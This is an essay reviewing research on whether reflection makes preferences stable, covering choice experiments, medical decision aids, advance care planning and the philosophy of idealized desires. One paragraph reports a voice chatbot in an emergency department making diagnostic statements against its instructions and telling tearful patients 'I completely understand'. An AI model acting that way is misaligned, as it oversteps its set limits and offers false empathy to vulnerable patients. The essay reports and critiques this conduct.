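*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports another group of experiments, which tested consistency without asking anyone to rate the same thing twice. Participants studied eight or ten gadgets, such as a pen with a built-in radio and a key chain that recorded voices, then chose between every possible pair. The researchers counted cycles, in which someone prefers the pen to the key chain and the key chain to a third gadget, but the third gadget to the pen. Eight gadgets form 56 sets of three, and random choices would make a quarter of these, or 14, circular on average.

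The researchers expected people to make fewer circular choices when they relied more on their feelings, and they encouraged that reliance in several ways. In an online experiment with 534 people, those who chose between pictures of the gadgets averaged 2.7 cycles, compared with 4.6 for those who chose between names. In a laboratory experiment, 88 students averaged 1.1 cycles with colour pictures and 2.2 with black-and-white ones. In another, 40 students chose while remembering a code. Those with a ten-digit code, which left less attention for analysis, averaged 0.7 cycles, compared with 1.9 for those with a three-digit code.

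Lee and colleagues tested whether pictures led to fewer cycles than names simply because pictures are easier to recognize or remember. The 75 students saw names, pictures or both. If easier recall explained the difference, adding names to the pictures should do no harm. But students who saw both averaged 1.2 cycles, nearly as many as the 1.4 for names alone and well above the 0.4 for pictures alone. The test was clever, but each group had only about 25 students.

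It's harder to rule out that people were following simpler rules. Someone keeping a ten-digit code in mind might always pick whichever gadget looks most fun, and so never contradict herself. Lee and colleagues reply that switching to a different rule should have changed the overall ranking of the gadgets, which did not differ significantly between conditions. With 40 students, however, the researchers could easily have missed such a difference.

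A simple rule would also fit the results of Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, whose students were most consistent when they judged only symmetry. They note that someone who rates apartments by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen will reach the same verdict every time. This may be why practice and deliberation seem to have opposite effects. Repeated hard choices could help people settle on a few considerations and how much each matters, whereas looking for reasons keeps bringing in new ones. If so, greater consistency is an improvement only when people settle on the considerations they care about.

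Lee and colleagues' participants usually made all their choices in two or three minutes. The researchers suggest spreading the choices over many days to see whether the pattern holds.

### Showing people their own contradictions

No one in these experiments was told when they had contradicted themselves. Economists have a particular interest in telling people this, because their theories of choice rest on axioms, basic rules that a rational person's choices are supposed to obey. One such rule, transitivity, forbids the circular choices that Lee and colleagues counted. People often make choices that break these rules, and it matters whether they would want to take those choices back.

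*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 remark that in reversing a preference "I have corrected an error." Savage defended an axiom called independence. Suppose you prefer one lottery ticket to another, but a coin toss will decide whether you get the ticket you pick or a third prize, which is the same whichever ticket you pick. Independence requires you to stick with the ticket you preferred.

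In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would agree with Savage after hearing the argument for the independence axiom, and many did not. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that violations persisted even after participants received explicit arguments for the axiom, and that Humphrey and Kruse replicated this finding in 2024. These results suggest that people who violate the axiom are not simply failing to notice that they do.

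Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, got a different result by showing people their own choices. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The students faced the same investments described in different ways. For example, a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a large income is the same as a 25% chance of it. Yet 26.1% of these returning students had initially chosen the riskier investment under one description and the safer one under the other.

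When two answers conflicted, the students saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense for the answers to be the same or different. They could then change one answer, both or neither. By the end of the second visit, students showed 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%, and made 5.3% of the possible circular choices, down from 38.1%.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to some of the choices and estimated that the variance of response errors fell by 70%. They found no evidence of a systematic change in how much risk people were willing to take, although their estimates of the average were imprecise. The exercise seems to have reduced noise without causing a shift, which is what people hope guided reflection will do, and few other experiments come as close.

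However, these figures describe answers at the end of the second visit, after the students had again seen where they contradicted themselves. They show that repeated correction made the answers more consistent, but not how much of the improvement from the first visit lasted through the weeks between visits.

### One contradiction, worked through

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, the chance to let a rule determine some of their choices. If a participant accepted a rule and the researchers later drew it for payment, the rule determined her lottery and she received whatever that lottery paid. Participants accepted the rules that were standard axioms about 85% of the time. They then chose between real lotteries, and broke the rules they had accepted about as often as the ones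 they had turned down.

An example screen in the paper shows what happened next. A participant has accepted a rule known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that if she picks an option from a set of three, she should still pick it when one of the other two is no longer available. She has also made choices involving these lotteries:

- black, a 20% chance of $10
- gray, a 40% chance of $6
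- white, a 20% chance of $7

She picked black when offered all three, but gray when offered only black and gray. White is worse than black because it has the same chance of a smaller prize, so its presence shouldn't affect how black compares with gray. But it may have made black look like a good deal.

She now sees the rule and both choices side by side. She can pick gray both times, pick black both times, give up the rule or change nothing. Suppose she thinks it over, decides she would rather have the better chance of winning, and changes her first choice to gray. Her two answers now agree and indicate that she prefers a 40% chance of $6 to a 20% chance of $10.

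The rule didn't require her to prefer gray, because picking black both times would have satisfied it equally well. A wish to obey the rule could therefore explain why she made her answers agree, but it doesn't fully explain why she settled on gray. The screen slightly favored black, because it explained that under the rule, her choice of black from the three would have meant black from the pair as well.

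### Preference or obedience

An experimenter who shows people a rule next to a choice that breaks it, and asks whether they want to change anything, is hinting that they should. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main approaches to this question as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the hint by also asking students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs. This shows they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. But it doesn't rule out obedience, because a student who wanted to please the experimenter by being consistent would also leave a consistent pair alone.

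Another of their results is more reassuring, because the students did not always conform when they had the same opportunity. Reconsidering did not reduce inconsistencies at all for one of the axioms, which concerns whether outcomes that could have happened but didn't should affect a choice.

Nielsen and Rehbeck devised a more direct test. They offered participants the opposite of each sensible rule as well, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should get C over A. Participants accepted these absurd rules only about 10% of the time. Those who accepted one and then broke it saw the same kind of neutrally worded screen as those who broke a sensible rule. If people change their choices merely to obey whatever rule they are shown, they should do so as readily for an absurd rule as for a sensible one.

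The table shows what people did when a choice broke a rule they had accepted. In the remaining cases, up to 12% of each row, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
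| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Its opposite | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Independence, online study | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online study | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

For the rule about irrelevant alternatives, obedience can't be the main reason people changed their choices. They changed them to fit the sensible rule more than five times as often as they did to fit the opposite rule, and they often gave up the opposite rule when they saw what it implied.

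For the independence axiom, however, participants in the online study of 500 people changed their choices to fit the axiom exactly as often as they did to fit its opposite. People with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom as to give it up, while high scorers did each about equally often. We would not expect these results if reflection were leading people to see that Savage was right.

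Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data, accounting for many of the violations coming from the same people. They found that the difference between axioms and their opposites held up only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the original findings but with smaller effects.

Their negative results for the other four axioms are not conclusive, partly because two of the opposites produced only seven and eight violations in the original laboratory study, too few to show a difference even if one exists. But together with the work of Slovic and Tversky, the evidence suggests that people willingly correct some contradictions, mostly those that are easy to see, and stand by others.

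Many people also left their contradictions unresolved. Some may have meant both answers, while others were probably tired. When participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule choose, they accepted more rules and so had more contradictions to review. They left 33% of these unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

People can also revise a choice by constructing a new preference, rather than by discovering one they already had or obeying a rule. One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the inconsistent choices "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to match the rule. Perhaps this person had no settled preference between those lotteries and used the rule to construct one. That would be a reasonable way to decide, but the new choice would depend partly on which rule the experimenter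 had offered. Asking the same question some weeks later, without showing the rule, would at least show whether the new preference had lasted.

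## 1995 to 2026: helping patients work out what matters to them

Most participants in the experiments described so far took home a poster, a few dollars or nothing. The stakes are higher in medicine, where other people act on what a patient says, sometimes years later, when she can no longer speak for herself. Hospitals therefore have long experience of prompting people to reflect and recording the result. Many use patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the benefits and harms of each option for a particular decision. These aids often include values clarification exercises, which help a patient work out which features of the choice matter most to her. Medical researchers use "values" loosely here, to cover anything from religious convictions to a dislike of needles.

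### The exercises

Suppose a woman with an arthritic knee is choosing between a knee replacement and a programme of exercise and painkillers. The simplest task is to list the pros and cons of each, which is close to giving reasons in the jam experiment. Her list may show that she cares about pain and surgical risks, but not how much risk she would accept to relieve the pain. She could instead rate each feature's importance from 0 to 10, but she could give everything a 10.

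Trade-off tasks prevent this. She might divide 100 points among the features, or choose between imaginary treatments, one with less pain and another with a shorter recovery. In a time trade-off, she states how many years of life she would give up to live the rest without the knee problem. In best–worst scaling, she repeatedly picks the most and least important items from short lists. *Perceptions of the Values and Outcomes to Improve Cancer Experiences (VOICE) tool* (2026) describes a best–worst scaling tool for older adults with advanced cancer. The tool covers seven aims, including living longer, staying independent and managing medical bills, and then suggests questions for patients to ask their doctors.

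A method called multicriteria decision analysis also calculates which option best fits the patient's answers. The example below uses invented scores out of 10 for how well each option does on each feature.

| Feature | Her points | Knee replacement | Exercise and painkillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain a year from now | 50 | 9 | 5 |
| Low risk of complications | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| Short recovery | 20 | 2 | 8 |
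| Overall fit | 100 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Knee replacement scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.8, so exercise fits better. But if she had divided her points 70, 20 and 10, knee replacement would have scored higher, 7.1 to 6.1. One bad night with the knee might lead her to move those 20 points. The calculation also ignores anything missing from the list, such as having to lift a grandson.

### Effects of the exercise and of the whole decision aid

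*Clarifying Values*, a 2013 review by Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, found mixed results in 13 trials that compared decision support with and without values clarification exercises. A 2021 review with the same title, by Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, covered 33 articles describing trials of 43 exercises. It excluded trials that did not test the exercise separately from the rest of the decision aid.

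In the 11 trials with usable data, people who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their stated values (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one fewer such choice for every 25 people. The exercises also reduced decisional conflict, which researchers measure with Annette O'Connor's 1995 questionnaire on how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel, and how unclear they are about their values. Across 14 trials, scores fell by 0.20 standard deviations, so a typical person who did an exercise would feel less conflicted than about 58% of those who didn't. This effect varied considerably between trials.

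Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024) covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants, but it compares whole decision aids with usual care. The table shows both reviews side by side.

| Outcome | Exercise alone (Witteman and colleagues) | Whole decision aid (Cochrane) |
|---|---|---|
| Match between values and choice | 4 points fewer mismatches | 1.75 times as many informed, matching choices |
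| Feeling conflicted or unclear | 0.20 standard deviations less decisional conflict | 7.9 points less unclear about values, out of 100 |
| Regret | Lower in three trials, no lower in two | No reliable difference (−1.2 points, interval −3.1 to 0.6) |

The 4-point figure is a better guide to what the exercise itself adds than the much larger improvement that decision aids seem to produce. With the aids, patients were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, so if 30 of every 100 did so under usual care, 52 or 53 would with an aid. But this measure counts only informed choices, and knowledge scores rose by about 12 points out of 100. A leaflet that taught patients the facts without affecting their values could therefore produce much of the improvement.

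Usual care can also greatly reduce decisional conflict. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* (2026), the average score fell from 57 to 10 among patients who received only counselling, and from 43 to 9 among those who also used a decision aid. After adjustment, the decision aid made no difference, although without the comparison group the fall from 43 to 9 would have looked like its effect.

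Giving reasons made the women in the poster study less satisfied later, but similar exercises have not been found to increase patients' regret. Witteman and colleagues had too few trials to combine, but none of the five that measured regret found an increase. In one trial, the exercise reduced regret, but only from a year after patients acted on their decision. The regret questionnaire includes a question about whether people would make the same choice again, so it partly measures their preference a second time. This second measurement is biased, though, because someone who has already had her knee replaced has good reason to make peace with the decision.

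### When a match is circular

A match between values and choice may not show that patients got what they wanted, because they often state those values during the guided reflection, just before they choose. The woman with the bad knee sees a screen showing that exercise fits her answers by 6.8 to 5.8. If she then picks exercise, researchers count a match, but she may have just followed the screen.

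Multicriteria decision analysis produced better matches than other exercises, and Witteman and colleagues suggest that this may be because it openly shows people which option fits what they have said. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), a trade-off exercise also improved the match, but without making patients feel clearer about their values or less conflicted.

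People can also make their values match their choice by changing the values, as the students choosing between jobs seem to have done, though for a few days at most. And the exercise can change the values it is supposed to measure. Witteman and colleagues summarize a 2013 trial about prostate cancer screening in which men who chose between imaginary tests were slightly less likely to name dying as the most important consideration. Rating and ranking the considerations made dying more important to the men. Neither exercise affected whether they intended to be screened. If two reasonable exercises change a man's stated values in opposite directions, a choice that matches one set of values may not match the other.

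Researchers also can't easily compare patients who have reflected with patients who haven't, because they have to ask patients in the control group about their values too. Those questions may prompt reflection, as they may have in the dating study.

Asking again later can reveal a problem that checking whether values match choices misses. Suppose the woman divides her points 50, 30 and 20 in March and chooses exercise, then divides them 70, 20 and 10 in May and chooses surgery. Her values match her choice both times, but relying on the March record in May would lead to the wrong treatment. It helps to ask again about both her points and her choice. If her choice stays the same but her points change, the points were probably a rationale she put together when asked. If her points stay the same but her choice changes, she may have learned something new about the treatments.

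How people are asked about their values also affects how repeatable their answers are. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026) reports that best–worst scaling gave more repeatable results than ranking for a set of ten life values. But the experiments lasted only minutes, so they show greater consistency but not whether the answers would stay stable over time.

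### How stable end-of-life preferences are

Stability matters most in advance care planning, where people discuss and often write down the care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The usual written form, an advance directive, is one of the oldest kinds of value record.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Other studies found much more stability. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2019), 81% of patients gave the same answer a month later and 68% never changed their answer during the follow-up.

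Part of this variation comes from how often researchers asked. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients whose answers changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic, and that researchers miss changes if they ask only twice. But noise alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose every patient has a settled view but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, because of a bad night or a misheard question. If researchers ask twice, 18% will seem to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, 52% will, which is also an average rise of about 7 points for each additional time.

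Longer studies didn't find more change, as they should have if preferences were drifting steadily. This is only weak evidence against drift, because there were just 15 studies and their patients were very different. Some of the changes had understandable causes. Patients were more likely to change their preferences after a recent hospital stay, when they felt hopeless or distressed, or when they misunderstood their prognosis. Someone who wants a different treatment because her cancer has spread isn't being inconsistent, but a record of her preferences from before it spread is still out of date.

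Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad aims and preferences for particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people over 24 weeks, found that at least 80% gave stable ratings to aims such as being comfortable and staying independent, compared with 61% for extending life. However, most people rated comfort and independence as important at every round, so their answers would often have agreed by chance. If people answered at random, with an 85% chance of calling an aim important each time, 62% would give the same answer three times running. With a 40% chance, 28% would. Allowing for chance agreement, the wish to live longer was not obviously less stable than the other aims.

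### Whether people who plan are steadier

*The stability of treatment preferences*, a 2014 review by Auriemma and colleagues, found that preferences were fairly stable, and more so among people with an advance directive. People choose whether to write a directive, so this difference may reflect who writes one rather than an effect of writing it.

Suppose half of a population has firm views, and 10% of them change their answer within a year. The other half is unsure, and 40% of them change. If 60% of the firm half and 20% of the unsure half write directives, and the directives have no effect, then 17.5% of people with directives will change their answer, compared with 30% of people without. Auriemma and colleagues also found more stability among better-educated people, who may differ from others in many ways that affect both planning and stability.

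Selection can also work in the other direction. People may start planning because their health is getting worse, and that decline could also make them change their minds. Of two newer studies in Murali and colleagues' review, one found that patients who had already planned were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die, and the other found no association.

Randomized trials avoid this problem. The review reports three in which planning between the times patients were asked their preferences had no significant effect on whether their answers changed. Two of these are reports from a single trial in Singapore, so there are two independent trials, both in patients with heart failure.

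### Two trials with a later asking

The best randomized evidence that a decision aid can steady preferences comes from a Boston trial with older people. They all heard a description of advanced dementia and said what kind of care they would want if they developed it. Some also watched a video of a patient with it. MDedge reports that six weeks later, 29% of those who had only heard the description (27 of 94) had changed their preference, compared with 6% of those who had also seen the video (5 of 84). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

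Among people given only the description, those who changed their minds mostly moved towards comfort care. Perhaps they gradually came to imagine dementia as the video had shown it to the others from the start, which would fit the view that people have one answer to discover. But a vivid film could also make a lasting impression without giving a balanced picture, and six weeks is a short follow-up for a document that may matter decades later. The video also only gave information and included no exercise for weighing up values.

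A Swiss trial called CLEAR has a much longer follow-up. It concerned code status, the record of whether staff should try to restart a patient's heart if it stops. Researchers randomly assigned junior doctors at six hospitals to a workshop on either general communication skills or discussing the prognosis and the patient's values using a checklist, pictures of resuscitation and a graph of realistic outcomes. The checklist led more patients to choose a do-not-resuscitate order and reduced their uncertainty by about 7 points (Becker and colleagues, 2025, *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*).

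In *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect*, Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2026) checked the records of 1,340 surviving patients an average of 3.2 years later. The first row below is calculated from their counts of patients who switched.

| | Checklist | Usual discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate order at first | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Switched to an order | 2.7% | 7.3% |
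| Switched away from one | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| Order at follow-up | 36.1% | 29.8% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 15 points to about 6, so roughly two-fifths of the shift persisted. These figures are approximate, partly because the paper's adjusted comparisons of the two kinds of switch show much smaller differences than its raw counts. Patients in the checklist group were no steadier overall, with 11.9% changing their code status compared with 12.4% of the others. More of them gave up a do-not-resuscitate order, mainly because more of them started with one. In both groups, about a fifth of those who started with an order later reversed it.

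Even two-fifths may be too high. The researchers used the record from each patient's most recent hospital stay, and 37% of patients had not been back, so their records presumably still showed their original answers. If so, all the switching happened among the readmitted patients, about 19% of whom changed in each group. Among them, do-not-resuscitate orders fell by 10.6 points in the checklist group and rose by 3.4 points in the other. If readmitted patients began with the same 15-point gap as everyone else, these changes would have closed it almost entirely. This suggests that much of the lasting effect may come from patients whom no hospital had asked again.

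Bissmann and colleagues suspect that the effect weakened because doctors without the training led the later discussions. The checklist group had also known more about resuscitation at the start, but by then both groups scored only 2.5 out of 6 on average. The first answer may be the better-informed one, as after a deliberative poll, but a patient may also have reversed it for a good reason, such as recovering from the illness that first brought her in.

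### Chatbots that ask patients about their values

Some hospitals and universities have begun to test chatbots for these conversations. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, first observed planning sessions at a hospital in Taiwan. A social worker there described a patient who said nothing during a consultation and chose every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions afterwards, until it emerged that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the decision changed. The follow-up questions may have uncovered a wish that the form had not recorded, although questions from shocked relatives also put pressure on a patient.

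The PreCare website has one chatbot that asks such follow-up questions, one that answers medical questions, and one that reviews the consequences of each option. Twelve people compared it with a version without the chatbots. They explored their values more, knew more and felt more confident with the chatbots, and 11 of them preferred the version that had them. But the noise experiments showed that people can feel surer of a preference without having settled it.

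Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested a voice chatbot called ED GOAL-AI with 55 older patients in an emergency department. In about four and a half minutes, it asked five questions, such as "What does a good day look like for you?" The 49 patients who finished felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their doctors. However, the chatbot made diagnostic statements to one patient, despite instructions not to, and told some tearful patients "I completely understand".

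There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the patients the same questions again. An emergency department is a convenient place to find people who need this conversation, but Murali and colleagues found in their review that distress and recent hospital stays were among the factors associated with changing preferences. A second conversation a few weeks after the patient goes home would be an obvious addition.

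Larger studies are under way, though their main aim is not to test whether reflection stabilizes preferences. *Project DECIDE II* (2025) describes a randomized trial of supported planning for people with dementia, which will measure how many of them complete valid documents, how much autonomy they have, and the burden on their relatives. A sister project is developing personalized chatbots. According to *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* (2025), a pilot trial of VOICE will examine conversations between patients and medical students playing oncologists.

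In Hong Kong, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, plan to combine a chatbot with nurses' advice for the families of nursing home residents. They describe families' belief in the benefits of aggressive treatment as a barrier to planning. Any good decision aid corrects mistaken beliefs about what a treatment can do. But some families may understand the odds and still want every treatment, and a programme that treats their view as an obstacle could end up persuading them instead of helping them work out what they want. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) warns that a chatbot can steer a patient even with accurate, neutral-sounding answers if they leave out a relevant alternative.

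## 1979 to 2024: whether a lasting view is the person's own

An answer that lasts for weeks after an exercise in reflection is not necessarily what the person really thinks, because people can hold on to mistakes for just as long. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after first denying it, and the researchers followed the effects on their behaviour for up to four months.

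If persistence were the only test, the resulting dislike of egg salad would count as a settled preference, even though it was based on an illness that never happened. So a view can last without being the person's own. Roughly, a view is her own if others could fairly treat it as representing her, for example when they have to decide on her behalf. Philosophers disagree about what that requires.

### Defending an answer one never gave

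Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others in Sweden developed a way of giving people false information about their own choices. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people picked the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes showed them the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had picked, and asked why they preferred it. People often failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

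The method avoids a weakness of the stockings demonstration, because someone who explains why she chose a face she had turned down can't be reporting a real reason for choosing it.

Researchers have since found choice blindness in supermarket taste tests, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony, according to *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). When Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. It was unclear whether this changed anyone's mind for long. In a 2014 experiment by another group, false feedback shifted people's preferences between faces, but the effect was gone a week later.

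The 2018 paper tested whether changes in political attitudes would last longer. People on a university campus rated 12 statements on a tablet, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement proposed returning Swedish elementary schools to state control. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The software had secretly moved two of these across the middle of the scale, so someone who had marked 80 might see a mark at 25. Everyone read the statements aloud and said where they stood, and a randomly chosen half also had to explain why. Participants could press a button to change any answer.

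A few minutes later, everyone rated the same statements again on paper, mixed in with new ones, and did so once more about a week later. Strandberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 140 people, then repeated it with 232.

People corrected about half of the switched answers and accepted the rest. The table shows how far their later ratings had moved towards the false answer, in points out of 100. The figures are sums of estimates from the paper's combined analysis of both experiments.

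| Response to the switched answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, gave no reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it, gave no reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A week later, people who had only read an accepted answer aloud kept about half of the shift, and those who had also defended it kept two-thirds. In the two experiments, 41% and 47% of accepted answers were then on the opposite side of the scale from the original, compared with 12% and 17% of answers the software had not changed.

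The effect of giving reasons is less certain than it appears in the table. In both experiments, people who had to explain themselves corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false answers, though this difference wasn't statistically reliable in the paper's models. If trying to defend an answer helps people notice that it's wrong, those who still accept it may have had the weakest views already. A fairer comparison includes everyone in each group, whether or not they made corrections. In that comparison, giving reasons added only about 3 points of movement, which could easily be chance.

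The evidence for the effect of the false feedback is stronger, because the software chose at random which answers to switch. Within minutes, switched answers had moved 12 to 13 points further than the others. After a week, the difference was still about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

This matters whenever an interviewer, human or automated, sums up what someone has said and asks whether the summary is right. If the summary is wrong, the interviewer is unintentionally repeating the experiment. People missed about half of the errors even when these reversed their position, and they may well miss subtler ones more often. If the interviewer then asks why the view matters, the person may give sincere reasons for something they never said, and the record will contain both the error and a defence of it in their own words. Asking again a week later may not expose the error,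 because by then the person may partly agree with it.

Correcting a mistake may not undo all of its effects. In the second experiment, people who spent longer on a false answer before correcting it moved further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that these participants had already begun to think of reasons for the false answer, but the participants may also have been less sure of their original view.

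The participants reasonably trusted a form that displayed their own answers, and people learn about their attitudes partly from what they have said and done. Strandberg and colleagues even find it encouraging, in a polarized time, that people can see support for positions other than their own. But the software could have moved the participants just as easily in the other direction. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg describes related studies run close to real elections, which also looked at voting intentions.

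### Desires that survive the facts

A natural response is that a view is someone's own if they would still hold it if they knew the truth. The philosopher Richard Brandt developed a standard of this kind in 1979. He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts and logic to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments.

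Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was three. Each time he feels the urge to cross the road, he pictures the hundreds of dogs that have walked past him without incident. By Brandt's standard, his aversion was irrational if it fades and rational if it stays. This test doesn't require anyone to tell him what he ought to want.

The standard deals well with the cases above. If we kept reminding the people who came to dislike egg salad that the suggestion was false, most would presumably lose the dislike. But a desire might also survive because it is stubborn. The man's fear passes the test if it is too deep for any amount of picturing to shift. Brandt accepted this, and counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would weaken it.

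Adrian Piper objects in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that Brandt has confused conditioning with deliberation. A therapist might wear down an old association to make a patient healthier, but that isn't the same as reasoning about what to want. Piper also objects that a claim about what exposure "would" do is already about an imagined situation, so Brandt can't use it to stay close to reality. This seems hasty, since we can often test what a treatment would do by trying it. The first objection is more serious. A surgeon who kept picturing an operation at dinner might lose her taste for meat without having discovered that she never really liked it.

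David Velleman raised a different problem in 1988. The same fact can be represented in different ways, and these can affect the same person differently. A campaigner could tell the woman near the wind farm that the turbines will kill forty birds a year, or show her forty photographs. Both are accurate. The photographs are more vivid, but they aren't obviously a better guide to what she wants. Showing her both doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide the order and how long she spends on each. In the Boston trial described earlier, a film of a patient with dementia led to different preferences from a spoken description of the disease.

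Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* describes and then criticizes Peter Railton's version of the idea, in which something is good for a person if an idealized self, fully informed and fully rational, would want her actual self to desire it. This helps with one difficulty, because someone who already knew everything would have no use for a library card but might still want her ignorant self to have one. It doesn't obviously help with Velleman's difficulty, because the idealized self must also have taken in the facts in some form.

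### Different routes to different selves

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith argued that the difficulty goes beyond how to present the facts. People's desires, habits and principles sometimes conflict, so reflection can't just correct their beliefs and leave their values as they are. Idealizing those values is meant to make them coherent. But if a person's true values just are whatever the idealizing procedure produces, we can't pick the right procedure by checking which one gets her values right.

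The order in which someone learns the same information might be enough to change the view they end up with. Suppose a man starts out neutral between giving his money to strangers and keeping it for his family. He hears one argument for each, each worth 2 points. He counts an argument in full unless it goes against his current leaning, in which case he counts half. If he hears the argument for strangers first, he ends up 1 point in favour of strangers (2 − 1), and if he hears the argument for his family first, he ends up 1 point in favour of his family.

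Deciding which habits of thought to remove from an ideal version of a person already involves a judgment about values. If someone gives more weight to an argument for what he already believes than to one against it, we might call him biased and say that his ideal version would weigh both equally. But he may regard some loyalty to his existing beliefs as a virtue.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this may see the book as a kind of brainwashing, while the egoist she would become after reading it would be grateful for the insight. It is unclear whether becoming fully informed includes reading the novel.

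Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among procedures. The first is to find one that is best whatever the person thinks, such as giving her all the facts, but facts alone don't tell her how to settle a conflict between two things she cares about. The second is to use the procedure she prefers now, but she may be torn about that too, or prefer one that would lock in her present mistakes. The third is to use the procedure she would prefer after idealization. This is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. It is also too easy to satisfy, because someone turned into an egoist by a procedure may well approve of it.

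He doesn't conclude that every option is acceptable, because different procedures might agree, or at least rule out the same bad options. Hardly any plausible version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks, for example. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks she can consult her possible selves as advisers but has to choose for herself which to follow. In the terms used at the start, this is a gap she can fill in several ways.

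How much this matters depends on how often sensible procedures lead to different results, which is partly an empirical question. The prostate screening trial is limited evidence that they sometimes do, because two exercises gave men different ideas of what mattered most.

### Values that suit the person

Valerie Tiberius offers a standard that relies less on imaginary advisers. She holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil values appropriate for them. Such values suit the person's emotions, desires and considered judgments, and the person can pursue them together over time.

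A law student might sincerely say that she values a career in law. She can defend the choice, but she dreads every working day, and the hours leave no time for the friends she also says she values. Her commitment could last for decades and still, by Tiberius's standard, be a poor value to organize her life around, because it doesn't suit her emotionally and gets in the way of other things she cares about.

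The account also explains why stability is worth wanting. Values such as friendship and scholarship take time to fulfil, so someone whose values change every month will fulfil few of them. Persistence therefore matters to her well-being, although it isn't enough by itself.

In a 2008 book on reflection and its limits, Tiberius defends the ideal of living by reflective values against the objection, drawn from Wilson and his colleagues' work, that looking for reasons leads people astray. She accepts that people often explain themselves badly and that dwelling on reasons can do harm, but concludes that wisdom includes knowing when to stop reflecting and pay attention to the music, the friend or the work. On this view, the experiments help show when reflection is useful, and people who take them seriously are reflecting well.

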